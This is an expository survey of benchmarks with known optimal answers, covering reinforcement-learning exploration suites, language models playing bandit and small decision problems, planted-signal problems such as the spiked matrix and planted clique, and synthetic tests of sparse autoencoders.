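The actor-critic method usually did worse than the other two, but it was the only one with a memory. In the memory test, the learner sees a signal at the first step and has to repeat it at the last. The actor-critic method succeeded when the test was up to 30 steps long and guessed at random beyond that. Osband and colleagues attributed the cutoff to having trained the network on stretches of 30 steps. A score on a complex video game would not have revealed this limit.

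A designer can tune a method to a public suite like this one. If "right" were the same button everywhere in deep sea, a network that favoured that button would reach the reward without exploring. bsuite prevents this by randomly assigning the buttons in each position, but it can't prevent every such shortcut. Osband and colleagues respond by comparing bsuite's experiments to the unit tests programmers use to check one function at a time, and say the suite is not a leaderboard. They give the example of a team that changes its agent to improve exploration but sees no gain on a large task. Either the change didn't improve exploration, or poor exploration wasn't limiting the agent's performance. A quick test on deep sea can help the team tell which explanation is right.

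This is a good defence of using bsuite to diagnose faults, but a weaker one of using its summary scores to choose an algorithm for a large problem, because the suite doesn't measure how much each difficulty matters in that problem.

### Colosseum

Conserva and Rauber (2022) chose problems more systematically in *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes*. Their benchmark, Colosseum, consists of 80 tabular MDPs that vary in two computable measures of difficulty. The diameter is the expected number of steps the best policy for the journey takes between the two states that are hardest to travel between. States are hard to visit when the diameter is large. The value norm measures how much the value of the next state varies by chance, at the state and action where it varies most. A large value norm makes values hard to estimate.

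The problems fall into four groups of twenty, each either episodic or continuous and either "ergodic" or "communicating". Episodic problems restart after a fixed number of steps, and continuous ones never do. In the ergodic groups, the environment sometimes replaces the learner's action with a random one, so every policy eventually visits every state. In the communicating groups, the learner can travel between any two states only if it chooses suitable actions.

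Conserva and Rauber compared versions of three algorithms that have theoretical guarantees. Q-learning updates an estimate of each action's value without modelling the transitions. UCRL2 plans with the most favourable model that fits its data, and the third algorithm is PSRL. The average regrets below are on a normalised scale on which 0 is optimal:

| Setting | Q-learning | PSRL | UCRL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
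| Episodic, ergodic | 0.81 | 0.30 | not run |
| Episodic, communicating | 0.83 | 0.35 | not run |
| Continuous, ergodic | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Continuous, communicating | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.28 |

Q-learning did badly in the continuous ergodic group because the random actions made its estimates unstable. PSRL's poor results in the continuous groups are partly due to the time limit. Each algorithm had ten minutes to learn from up to 500,000 steps, and PSRL often ran out of time before completing a quarter of them. Its regret there partly reflects slow computation, so we can't use it to judge how well PSRL uses data. Results also varied greatly between problems of the same type, which is a reason to distrust conclusions from a single RiverSwim or grid problem. Conserva and Rauber chose each algorithm's settings on randomly generated problems to reduce overfitting to the benchmark.

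A more basic objection is that tables remove the need to generalise. A tabular learner cannot apply what it learns about one state to any other. A robot with a camera almost never sees the same image twice, so it can learn only by treating similar images alike. An algorithm that explores well in a table may have no practical equivalent for images. PSRL, for example, needs a probability distribution over whole environments, which is hard to maintain when the environment is complex.

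Colosseum can present each state as an observation, such as a vector or a noisy signal, without changing the underlying table or its optimum. Conserva and Rauber ran four neural-network agents this way, but they gave each state its own fixed vector, so the agents had only a modest need to generalise. BRIDGE, a later data set, compares exact solutions with deep learning results on more familiar benchmarks.

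### Language models on bandits

A language model can play a bandit game through text. The prompt describes the arms and lists earlier choices and payouts, and the model names its next choice. Its weights don't change, so any learning has to come from reading the history. Researchers usually compare it with two standard algorithms. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to each arm's average payout and picks the arm with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the arm is tried more often. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout rate for each arm, based on its successes and failures so far, and picks the arm with the highest draw. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a bound on Thompson sampling's regret that grows roughly as the square root of the number of pulls.

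Early models explored poorly. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) used the five-armed problem described above. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best arm after the early rounds in over 60% of runs. It explored well only when the prompt hinted that it should explore, summarised the results for each arm and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Models also committed too early in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), where they delegated each of 50 tasks to one of two partners. They usually settled on one partner within a few rounds, even when it was the worse one.

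*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) measured the rewards that language models earned on a two-armed problem with reward probabilities of 75% and 25%. Always choosing the better arm earns 75 rewards per 100 trials on average. At their best settings, Gemini 2.5 earned 74.2, GPT-4.1 73.2 and DeepSeek 72.7, which implies regrets of about 0.8, 1.8 and 2.3. But the better arm was labelled X, and the models almost always chose X first, so part of their success came from a preference for the label. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) also found that option names bias exploration.

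Gemini earned only 50.1 rewards at a setting that made its answers more random, no more than choosing by coin flip would earn. Wang and colleagues attribute this to invalid answers, but only about 2% of answers were invalid, which could directly reduce the total by about two rewards per run.

They also ran a version in which both arms gave a reward 25% of the time. Every policy then has zero regret, yet at the least random setting the models chose the same arm at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. Regret therefore can't detect a rigid habit unless it lowers the expected reward on the problem being tested. Wang and colleagues limited the models to one-token answers, which left no room for reasoning.

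*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's errors came more from failing to act on its calculations than from the calculations themselves. The researchers asked Gemma2 27B, a fairly small model, to calculate the UCB scores and act on them. It identified the right arm in 87% of cases, but in those cases it chose that arm only 21% of the time. It chose the best-scoring arm among those it had already tried 58% of the time. When the researchers made it try every arm once at the start, it almost matched UCB.

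Training models on bandits brings back the problem of tuning to the test. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that trained models had lower regret, even in games six times longer than those in training, but had learned short-sighted policies that favoured immediate reward. A researcher who measured only regret might conclude that the models had learned to explore.

UCB is also an imperfect standard for short games. With 20 arms and 50 pulls, the larger Gemma2 models had lower regret than UCB, which Schmied and colleagues attributed to the small number of pulls. Comparison with a player who already knows the best arm is too strict, because every learner must use some pulls to find it.

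*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by calculating the best possible strategy for a player who starts without that knowledge. In the game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and each of the others shows red 50% of the time. The player samples buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then names the biased one. The states in the calculation are the player's possible beliefs about which button is biased.

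The optimal strategy succeeds in 67.8% of games. People succeeded in about 61%, and the best language model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well. Guiomar and colleagues distinguished losses due to poor sampling from those due to faulty conclusions by calculating how often a perfect reasoner would have succeeded with the samples each player had collected. Extended reasoning reduced the models' losses from faulty conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but their losses from poor sampling by only 3.0. Every model sampled worse than people did on average.

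At least one newer model shows a similar benefit from reasoning. On a synthetic task in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.5 had a normalised regret of 0.029 without reasoning and 0.005 with it. In a harder version of the task, the figures were 0.034 and 0.021. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained little from reasoning in either version.

### Language models on problems with several states

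Bandits don't test planning, because a choice never changes which options come next. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, used a three-state RiverSwim. Reflexion, a common agent design in which the model writes itself advice after each episode, stopped trying to swim upstream and took the reward of 0.005 per step. Arumugam and Griffiths then had language models carry out the steps of PSRL. With GPT-4o, regret grew in proportion to the number of episodes. With o1-mini, a reasoning model, regret was about as low as with ordinary PSRL, although planning errors returned on a longer river.

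A method can do well on tests that don't require difficult exploration and fail on one that does. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes an agent that did at least as well as tabular Q-learning on six small MDPs. When Arumugam and Griffiths tested the same design on a combination lock with 720 possible codes, it never found a reward and behaved randomly.

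Performance also depends on the examples in the prompt. In *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026), a fine-tuned model came within about 3% of the optimum on five-step MDPs when the prompt included two examples of optimal play, but the gap was about 20% with examples of random play. The 3% figure therefore reflects, in part, how well the model uses a demonstration.

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models search a tree in which some branches give high rewards early and then stop improving. With 36 queries, GPT-5 without extended reasoning reached 58% of the maximum reward, while a simple randomised rule reached 94%. The researchers designed both the misleading branches and the rule, so the comparison may favour the rule. Models also often did better when they split their queries among several independent searches. The best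 possible single search is at least as good as any such split, so this result is evidence of poor exploration that doesn't depend on the rule.

Regret can also show that many of a model's mistakes do little harm. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) describes a simulated coding agent with 46 states, scored by average time per task. The policy computed exactly from a table of the simulation's probabilities took 29.94 minutes. A language model that chose the moves itself agreed with that policy in only 54% of states, but took 32.96 minutes, about 10% longer. When the model instead estimated the probabilities and a computer solved the resulting table, the time was again 29.94 minutes. The exact solution was not optimal for the simulated world, because the table left out hidden variables. A controller that estimated those variables took 27.9 minutes.

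## Hidden patterns planted in random data

A computer can calculate the answers to control problems and small tables. In a planted problem, the experimenter hides the answer in random data, as Korznikov and colleagues did with their random directions. Detection means telling whether the data contains a pattern or is pure noise, and recovery means finding the pattern. For recovery, *BBP Phase Transition for a Doubly Sparse Deformed Model* (2026) requires only that the estimate correlate with the true signal.

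When a method misses a planted pattern, the method may be weak, or the data may not contain enough information for any method to find the pattern. Mathematicians can often work out which is true, because the experimenter chose the distributions of the noise and the pattern.

### The spiked matrix

The simplest planted problem hides a list of $n$ numbers, $x$, in a symmetric matrix of noise:

$$Y = \lambda\, x x^\top + W .$$

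The squares of the numbers in $x$ add up to 1, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal. $W$ is symmetric, and its entries are otherwise independent Gaussian noise with variance $1/n$. For example, $Y$ could be a table of how similar $n$ people's opinions look. If $x$ is positive for one political camp and negative for the other, the signal slightly raises the entries for pairs in the same camp and lowers the rest.

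The standard method estimates $x$ with the leading eigenvector of $Y$, the unit vector $v$ that satisfies $Yv = \mu v$ for the largest possible $\mu$. Its score is the squared overlap $(x \cdot v)^2$, which is 1 for a perfect estimate and about $1/n$ for a random guess.

We can calculate this score for large $n$. Substituting the formula for $Y$ into $Yv = \mu v$ and solving for $v$ gives

$$v = \lambda\,(x \cdot v)\,(\mu I - W)^{-1} x .$$

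Multiplying both sides by $x^\top$ and cancelling $x \cdot v$ leaves $1 = \lambda\, g(\mu)$, where $g(\mu) = x^\top(\mu I - W)^{-1}x$. The eigenvalues of the noise alone lie between −2 and 2. For $\mu > 2$, random matrix theory gives $g + 1/g = \mu$, with $g$ falling from 1 towards 0 as $\mu$ grows. So $g = 1/\lambda$ has a solution only if $\lambda > 1$, and that solution is $\mu = \lambda + 1/\lambda$. For smaller $\lambda$, no eigenvalue stands out from the noise.

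The overlap follows from the fact that $v$ has length 1, which means that $1 = \lambda^2 (x \cdot v)^2 \,(-g'(\mu))$. Differentiating $g + 1/g = \mu$ gives $-g'(\mu) = 1/(\lambda^2 - 1)$, so

$$(x \cdot v)^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{\lambda^2} .$$

| Signal strength $\lambda$ | Leading eigenvalue | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 2 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 2.03 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
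| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 |

If the direction of $x$ is uniformly random, no method can beat the leading eigenvector on average. Rotating this kind of noise doesn't change its distribution, so only the eigenvectors of $Y$ distinguish one direction from another. A new method that scores 0.1 at $\lambda = 1.2$ is therefore failing to use information in the data, but a score of zero at $\lambda = 0.8$ doesn't count against it. The formulas are exact only as $n$ grows without limit, and in small matrices the change at $\lambda = 1$ is gradual.

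The limit can be lower if $x$ has a known structure, for instance if most of its entries are zero. The leading eigenvector does not use this structure. *Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization* (2016) shows that when $x$ is sparse enough, a method with unlimited computing time could detect it at some strengths below 1. The threshold for fast algorithms appears to stay at 1. "Fast" here means polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. Between the two thresholds, the data contain enough information to detect $x$, but no known fast algorithm can do so.

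### Planted clique

This gap is much wider in the planted clique problem. The experimenter takes $n$ points, or vertices, and joins each pair by an edge with probability 1/2, then picks $k$ of them and adds every missing edge between those $k$, making them a clique.

Random graphs also contain cliques by chance. In a graph with $n$ vertices, the expected number of cliques of size $k$ is $\binom{n}{k}\,2^{-k(k-1)/2}$. This drops below 1 before $k$ reaches $2\log_2 n$, which is about 40 for a million vertices. A planted clique larger than this is almost certainly the largest in the graph, so an exhaustive search would find it, but the search would have to cover about $10^{192}$ groups of 40 vertices.

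The known fast algorithms need a clique of roughly $\sqrt{n}$ vertices, or 1,000 in a graph of a million. The square root comes from the random variation in how many neighbours each vertex has. An ordinary vertex has about 500,000 neighbours, with a standard deviation of 500, and belonging to a clique of size $k$ adds about $k/2$. A clique of 40 therefore adds only 20 neighbours, while a clique of 1,000 adds 500, a full standard deviation. Picking the vertices with the most neighbours still fails at this size, because a few of the million vertices will be nearly five standard deviations above average by luck. More sophisticated algorithms combine evidence from larger parts of the graph.

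Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques*, describe how algorithms have come to recover smaller cliques. An algorithm from 1998 recovered cliques of $10\sqrt{n}$ vertices in about $n^3$ steps, and one from 2015 reached $0.61\sqrt{n}$ in about $n^2$. Their own algorithm reaches $0.332\sqrt{n}$. It places small, nearly tree-shaped patterns in every position on the graph. For each position, it multiplies together +1 for every edge of the pattern that is present and −1 for every edge that is missing, then adds up the products. The products tend to cancel in pure noise, but every product is +1 inside a clique.

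This takes about as long as multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices, which meant $n^{2.37}$ steps when Kunisky and Mao released their paper in September 2026. Two weeks later, according to *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026), OpenAI released a method found by AI that multiplies matrices in about $n^{2.25}$ steps. This made the clique algorithm faster without any change to its design.

An algorithm can find still smaller cliques if it runs longer. It guesses two members of the clique and keeps only the vertices adjacent to both. This leaves about a quarter of the vertices but all the other members of the clique, so the clique is now about twice as large relative to the square root of the number of vertices. For a clique of $\lambda\sqrt{n}$ vertices, a random guess is right about once in $n/\lambda^2$ tries, so each halving of the clique size multiplies the running time by roughly $n$. Kunisky and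 Mao also reduced the computation this trick requires, but in polynomial time it still reaches only fixed fractions of $\sqrt{n}$. No known polynomial-time algorithm finds cliques of, say, $n^{0.4}$ vertices.

### Planted partition

In the planted partition problem, also called the stochastic block model, the experimenter divides the vertices into $q$ communities, makes edges more likely within communities than between them, and gives the method only the edges.

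Physicists predicted that fast recovery becomes possible at the Kesten–Stigum threshold, $d\lambda^2 = 1$. Here $d$ is the average number of neighbours per vertex, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly edges are concentrated within communities, from 0 when community makes no difference to 1 when every edge joins two vertices in the same community. With two equal communities and an average of five neighbours, the threshold is $\lambda = 0.447$, so about 3.6 of a vertex's five neighbours belong to its own community. In this two-community case, fast algorithms do better than guessing above the threshold, and no method can do so below it.

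Whether there is a gap depends on the number of communities. *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees* (2022) proved that there is no gap for three and four communities, provided the average number of neighbours is large enough. The proof uses a simpler problem, in which a label spreads from the root of a tree with random errors. The problem is to determine whether the distant branches still contain information about the root. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the results OpenAI released in October, lists a paper on exact thresholds for three- and four-state reconstruction.

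*Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) explains that with five or more communities, recovery is possible in principle below the Kesten–Stigum threshold, but that no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. The paper gives evidence that even considerably slower algorithms fail there, as long as the number of communities is well below $n^{1/8}$.

Chin, Mossel and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic block models with many communities and the Kesten–Stigum bound*, found a fast algorithm that works below the Kesten–Stigum threshold when the number of communities $q$ is much larger than $\sqrt{n}$. The algorithm counts walks through the graph that never immediately turn back. They also proposed a new threshold for this case. Carpentier, Giraud and Verzelen (2025), in *Phase Transition for Stochastic Block Model with more than $\sqrt{n}$ Communities*, then showed that a broad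 class of algorithms fails below the new threshold at any density of edges, and that recovery above it is possible in more cases than Chin and colleagues had covered. A follow-up, *Phase Transition for Stochastic Block Model with more than $\sqrt{n}$ Communities (II)* (2025), addressed the remaining edge densities.

The original prediction was for a fixed number of communities. Someone who applied it to a graph with a million vertices and 50,000 communities might have accepted an algorithm's failure as unavoidable when another algorithm could succeed.

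### How firm the limits are

The statistical limits are proven, but the limits on fast algorithms are mostly conjectures. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that most results of the second kind show only that a problem is at least as hard as another problem that researchers already believe to be hard, and advises reading them critically. That other problem is often planted clique, so a fast algorithm for finding cliques much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$ would undermine the conjectured limits for many other problems.

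The evidence that no fast algorithm exists for small planted cliques comes from showing that whole families of algorithms fail. *Multiple Planted Structures Below $\sqrt{n}$* (2026) extends some of this evidence to graphs with several planted cliques. One widely used family is low-degree polynomials, which include counts of small patterns. The low-degree conjecture held that, for symmetric problems with some extra random noise, no fast algorithm can distinguish planted data from noise if these polynomials can't. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted a version that covered somewhat slower algorithms. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) refuted the standard version and suggested that a correct one needs a further condition. Neither result provides a fast algorithm for small planted cliques, so the predicted limit for that problem still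 stands, but the general support for it is weaker.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a worst-case assumption that the hardest 3SAT problems take exponential time. The refutation doesn't affect the conjectured limit for planted clique, which concerns random graphs and doesn't follow from that hypothesis.

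AI has also helped prove limits on what algorithms can do. *The Kikuchi Hierarchy is Sharp for $k$XOR* (2026) studies a planted problem built from equations that each involve $k$ hidden bits. The researchers developed a technique for analysing one family of algorithms, and GPT 5.5 helped them adapt it to prove matching lower bounds.

A method that fails between the two thresholds is therefore no worse than any known fast method, although someone may find a better one. Failing above the computational threshold is much stronger evidence of a fault, because another fast method succeeds on the same data.

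### Teacher–student tests and sparse parity

The hidden pattern can also be a rule. In a teacher–student test, the experimenter labels random inputs with a fixed "teacher", often a small network with random weights. A "student" then trains on the labelled examples, and the experimenter measures how much the trained student differs from the teacher.

Suppose the teacher multiplies 100 Gaussian inputs by 100 weights and adds up the results, with no noise. Each example gives one linear equation for the weights. If the experimenter also drew the weights from a Gaussian distribution, the best possible student has an expected squared error of $1 - m/100$ after $m$ examples, as a fraction of its initial error. This error falls to half after 50 examples and to zero after 100, so a student that needs 300 is using its data poorly. The limit depends on what the designer may assume about the weights.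 If the designer knows that every weight is +1 or −1, a single example is enough in principle, because each of the $2^{100}$ possible teachers would give it a different label.

Sparse parity is a harder rule. Each of $n$ inputs is randomly +1 or −1, and the label is the product of $k$ of them. The learner has to find out which $k$ inputs determine the label. Any group of inputs that leaves out even one of these $k$ has no correlation with the label, so the learner can't find them one at a time by looking for correlations.

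With 51 inputs and $k = 4$, there are 249,900 possible groups. Each example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so 30 examples almost always leave only the right group. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, can also find it from slightly more than 51 examples, but it fails if even a small fraction of the labels are wrong.

Networks trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, need far more data. One example is a hidden unit whose weights all start at +1 or −1 and which is active when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. Up to a common scale, the average first adjustment to a weight is 0.00115 if its input belongs to the hidden group and 0.00007 if it doesn't. The learner could identify the group from this difference, but individual examples vary so much that it has to average about 380,000 of them to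 detect it. With $k = 2$, the average adjustment for an input in the group is 0.056, and about 160 examples are enough.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) found in experiments that many kinds of network learn sparse parities, even though nothing in their design favours rules with few inputs. The number of training steps grew roughly as a power of $n$, with an exponent that increases with $k$. That number is close to the theoretical minimum for gradient descent when some labels are wrong. The training curve stayed flat for a long time, but other measurements showed steady progress. A researcher who looked only at accuracy and stopped early would wrongly conclude that the network couldn't learn the rule.

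### Typical draws and harder data

All these results describe typical draws from a distribution that the experimenter chose. Real data may have different noise, and the best method may change with it. Mergny, Ko and Krzakala (2024), in *Spectral Phase Transition and Optimal PCA in Block-Structured Spiked models*, studied spiked matrices in which some blocks are noisier than others. They had to transform the matrix before its leading eigenvector could reach the optimal threshold.

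A single bad measurement can hide the signal from the leading eigenvector. In a large spiked matrix with $\lambda = 2$, the signal produces an eigenvalue of 2.5. If an error changes one entry and its mirror image to 10, those two entries produce an eigenvalue of about 10.1. The leading eigenvector is then concentrated almost entirely on the two people whose entry is wrong, and its overlap with the signal falls from 0.75 to nearly zero.

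An adversary can deliberately exploit a method's assumptions. Kunisky and Mao consider an adversary who chooses which vertices form the clique. A randomized algorithm can defeat this by shuffling the vertices first, but shuffling doesn't help if the adversary can also delete edges. In a graph of a million vertices, each member of a planted clique of 10,000 has about 5,000 extra neighbours, or ten standard deviations, so counting neighbours easily finds the clique. If the adversary deletes 5,000 edges from each member to vertices outside the clique, the members have about as many neighbours as other vertices. An exhaustive search would still find the clique, because it is intact.

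Feige and Krauthgamer published a method in 2000 that tolerates such deletions, using a technique called semidefinite programming. Kunisky and Mao note that, on ordinary planted cliques, the analyses of such methods seem to require larger cliques than other algorithms need, and sometimes allow very long running times. A benchmark made only of random draws would rank Feige and Krauthgamer's method below algorithms that an adversary could defeat by deleting edges.

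## Feature-finding methods tested on synthetic features

Planted cliques and spiked matrices contain only one or a few hidden patterns. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks think their data mix thousands. They build artificial mixtures of known patterns to test the tools meant to separate them.

### Superposition

A language model represents its input text as lists of numbers called activations. Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, uses 2,304 numbers per word or word fragment at each layer. According to a popular hypothesis, every concept the model represents, such as "this text is in French", has its own direction in this 2,304-dimensional space. The activations are then the sum of the directions of all the concepts present, each multiplied by its strength. Researchers call these concepts features.

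In a 2,304-dimensional space, at most 2,304 directions can be at right angles to each other, but a model may need many more features than that. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Some directions must then overlap, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others.

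This works because most features are absent most of the time. Suppose two features, both zero or positive, share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. Replacing negative values of $h$ with zero gives $f_1$ whenever $f_2$ is absent, and doing the same to $-h$ gives $f_2$ whenever $f_1$ is absent. If each is present 1% of the time, independently of the other, both are present in one of every 10,000 data points on average. A purely linear readout does much worse, leaving at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, as Shi and colleagues note.

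Spaces with many dimensions have room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. Researchers measure overlap with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (*SynthSAEBench*, 2026) calculate that among ten trillion random directions in 6,000 dimensions, a direction's similarity to its closest neighbour is about 0.1.

### Sparse autoencoders

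A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the mixing. Its encoder turns the activations $x$ into a longer list $z$ of "latents", most of which are zero. Its decoder gives each latent a direction and adds up the active ones to reconstruct $x$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ to bring $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping few latents active. The hope is that only the true feature directions allow an accurate reconstruction from so few parts. The main versions differ in how they choose the active latents:

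| Version | How it chooses active latents |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Sets negative values to zero and penalises the total of the rest |
| TopK | Keeps the $k$ largest for each data point |
| BatchTopK | Keeps $k$ per data point on average |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each latent |
| Matryoshka | Also makes smaller groups of latents reconstruct the data on their own |
| Matching Pursuit | Picks one at a time, subtracting its contribution before the next pick |

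Training a network doesn't produce a list of the concepts its weights encode. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) gives this lack of ground truth as a reason to doubt interpretations based on SAEs. Researchers can read the texts that activate a latent and describe what they have in common, but a sensible description doesn't show that the network uses the feature. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) found that SAEs often got similar description and reconstruction scores whether the language models they were trained on had random or trained weights. The features an SAE finds also depend on its random starting point. Chanin cites a finding that only about 30% of them reappear when researchers retrain the SAE from a different start.

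Synthetic data supply the missing list, because each data point is a sum of known directions $d_i$ with random strengths $c_i$:

$$x = \sum_i c_i\, d_i, \qquad \text{with most } c_i = 0 .$$

The SAE receives only $x$. After training, the experimenter compares its decoder directions with the $d_i$.

### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

Korznikov and colleagues placed their 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents, matching the data. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200, where a feature counts as recovered if some latent has a similarity to it above 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none. Yet these three versions explained about 67% of the variance in the data, which many researchers would consider a reasonably good reconstruction.

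A rough calculation shows that a careful search through the wrong directions could still explain about 92% of the variance. Among 3,200 random directions unrelated to the true ones, the closest to any given data point in 100 dimensions has a cosine similarity to it of about 0.35 and accounts for about 12% of its squared length. Subtracting that part and repeating the search, for 20 rounds in total, leaves $0.88^{20}$, or about 8%, of the squared length. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues think it succeeded because its strict limit of 20 active latents per data point allowed fewer alternatives.

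In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in one data point in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. Almost all the features they found were common.

How much this matters depends on what the SAE is used for. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all appearances, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE that learned only these common features could describe most of what appears in typical data, but would be useless to someone looking for a rare feature. No version recovered the rare features, so the experiment can't show whether a better method would have found them.

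### Partly random SAEs on a real model

Korznikov and colleagues then asked whether the usual scores would reveal such failures in a real model. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B but prevented one part from learning freely. In one variant the decoder kept its random starting directions, and in another the encoder did. In a third, the "soft-frozen" variant, the decoder directions could move, but only within a similarity of 0.8 to their starting points. The scores below are for BatchTopK with 160 active latents:

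| SAE | Explained variance | Detecting a concept from one latent | Editing one fact without disturbing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A language model's descriptions of the latents predicted their activity with an accuracy of 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

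Across three model layers and two SAE versions, fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the random baselines of Korznikov and colleagues in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for concept detection and 20 of 30 for editing. Their conclusion that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is therefore too strong.

The soft-frozen decoder can also still learn a lot. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting point, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This may be why the soft-frozen SAE did so much better at editing than the one with a fully random decoder. The result for concept detection is more troubling, because there a fully random decoder lowered the score by only 0.03.

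### Correlated and hierarchical features

Korznikov and colleagues let every feature appear independently, but real concepts are related. For example, a text about golden retrievers is also about dogs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso included these relations in SynthSAEBench, a standard artificial dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. They arranged 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and each parent can have at most one active child at a time. They also added weaker correlations between features. The most common feature has a base probability of 40% and the rarest 0.05%, and an average data point has 34 active features.

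The SAEs have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because researchers assume a real model has more features than any SAE has latents. One score, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call MCC, pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the similarity of their directions. The other, F1, measures whether the latent is active at the right times by combining precision, the share of the latent's activations that occur when the feature is present, with recall, the share of the feature's appearances in which the latent is active.

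Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, but reconstructed the data poorly. For comparison, the researchers trained a linear classifier for each of the 4,096 most common features on data with the true labels. These classifiers had an average F1 of 0.97, so the activations contain nearly all the information needed to tell when a feature is active, although the SAEs had to find the features without labels.

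Matching Pursuit reconstructed the data best but had poor F1 and MCC scores. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, its reconstructions got better while its feature recovery got worse. In the calculation with random directions, 25 picks from 4,096 unrelated directions explained about 20% of the variance in 1,536 dimensions but over 70% in 256. This suggests that when there are fewer dimensions, a method that searches carefully for each data point can reconstruct the data well without learning the true features.

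Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that more flexible encoders easily overfit in this way. However, *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a flexible method, ConSDL, that replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for every data point and penalises directions that are active together and too similar. It recovered nearly all the features in 16 synthetic settings, with 3,072 to 12,288 features in 768 dimensions. Optimising separately for each data point therefore does not by itself cause overfitting. But the features in these settings had no correlations or hierarchy, so ConSDL has yet to be tested on the difficulties built into SynthSAEBench.

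### Why the studies rate the same SAEs differently

BatchTopK looks almost worthless in one study and respectable in the other. Much of the difference comes from the test rather than from the SAE:

| | Korznikov and colleagues | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |
|---|---|---|
| Features and dimensions | 3,200 in 100 | 16,384 in 768 |
| Similarity of a feature to its closest neighbour | about 0.36 | about 0.15 |
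| Latents in the SAE | 3,200 | 4,096 |
| Frequency of the rarest feature | 1 in 316,000 (uneven version) | 1 in 2,000 |
| Features that count | all | one per latent |
| Measure of recovery | share with a close match | average similarity, F1 |

An SAE that learned the 4,096 most common features perfectly and ignored the rest would get a perfect score on SynthSAEBench. The same SAE would score only 25% if the experimenter counted every feature, as Korznikov and colleagues do. In the version of their test where features vary in frequency, about half of the features are also rarer than the rarest feature in SynthSAEBench. The choice of measure can matter just as much. If every latent had a similarity of 0.75 to its feature, the average would be 0.75, but no latent would pass a threshold of 0.8.

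These differences don't fully explain the disagreement, which persists on the same data. Korznikov and colleagues tested their four versions on SynthSAEBench. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between true features and their closest latents was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. Allowing 100 active latents raised all four figures, but Matryoshka still scored lowest. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the same data, including JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka versions, and their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

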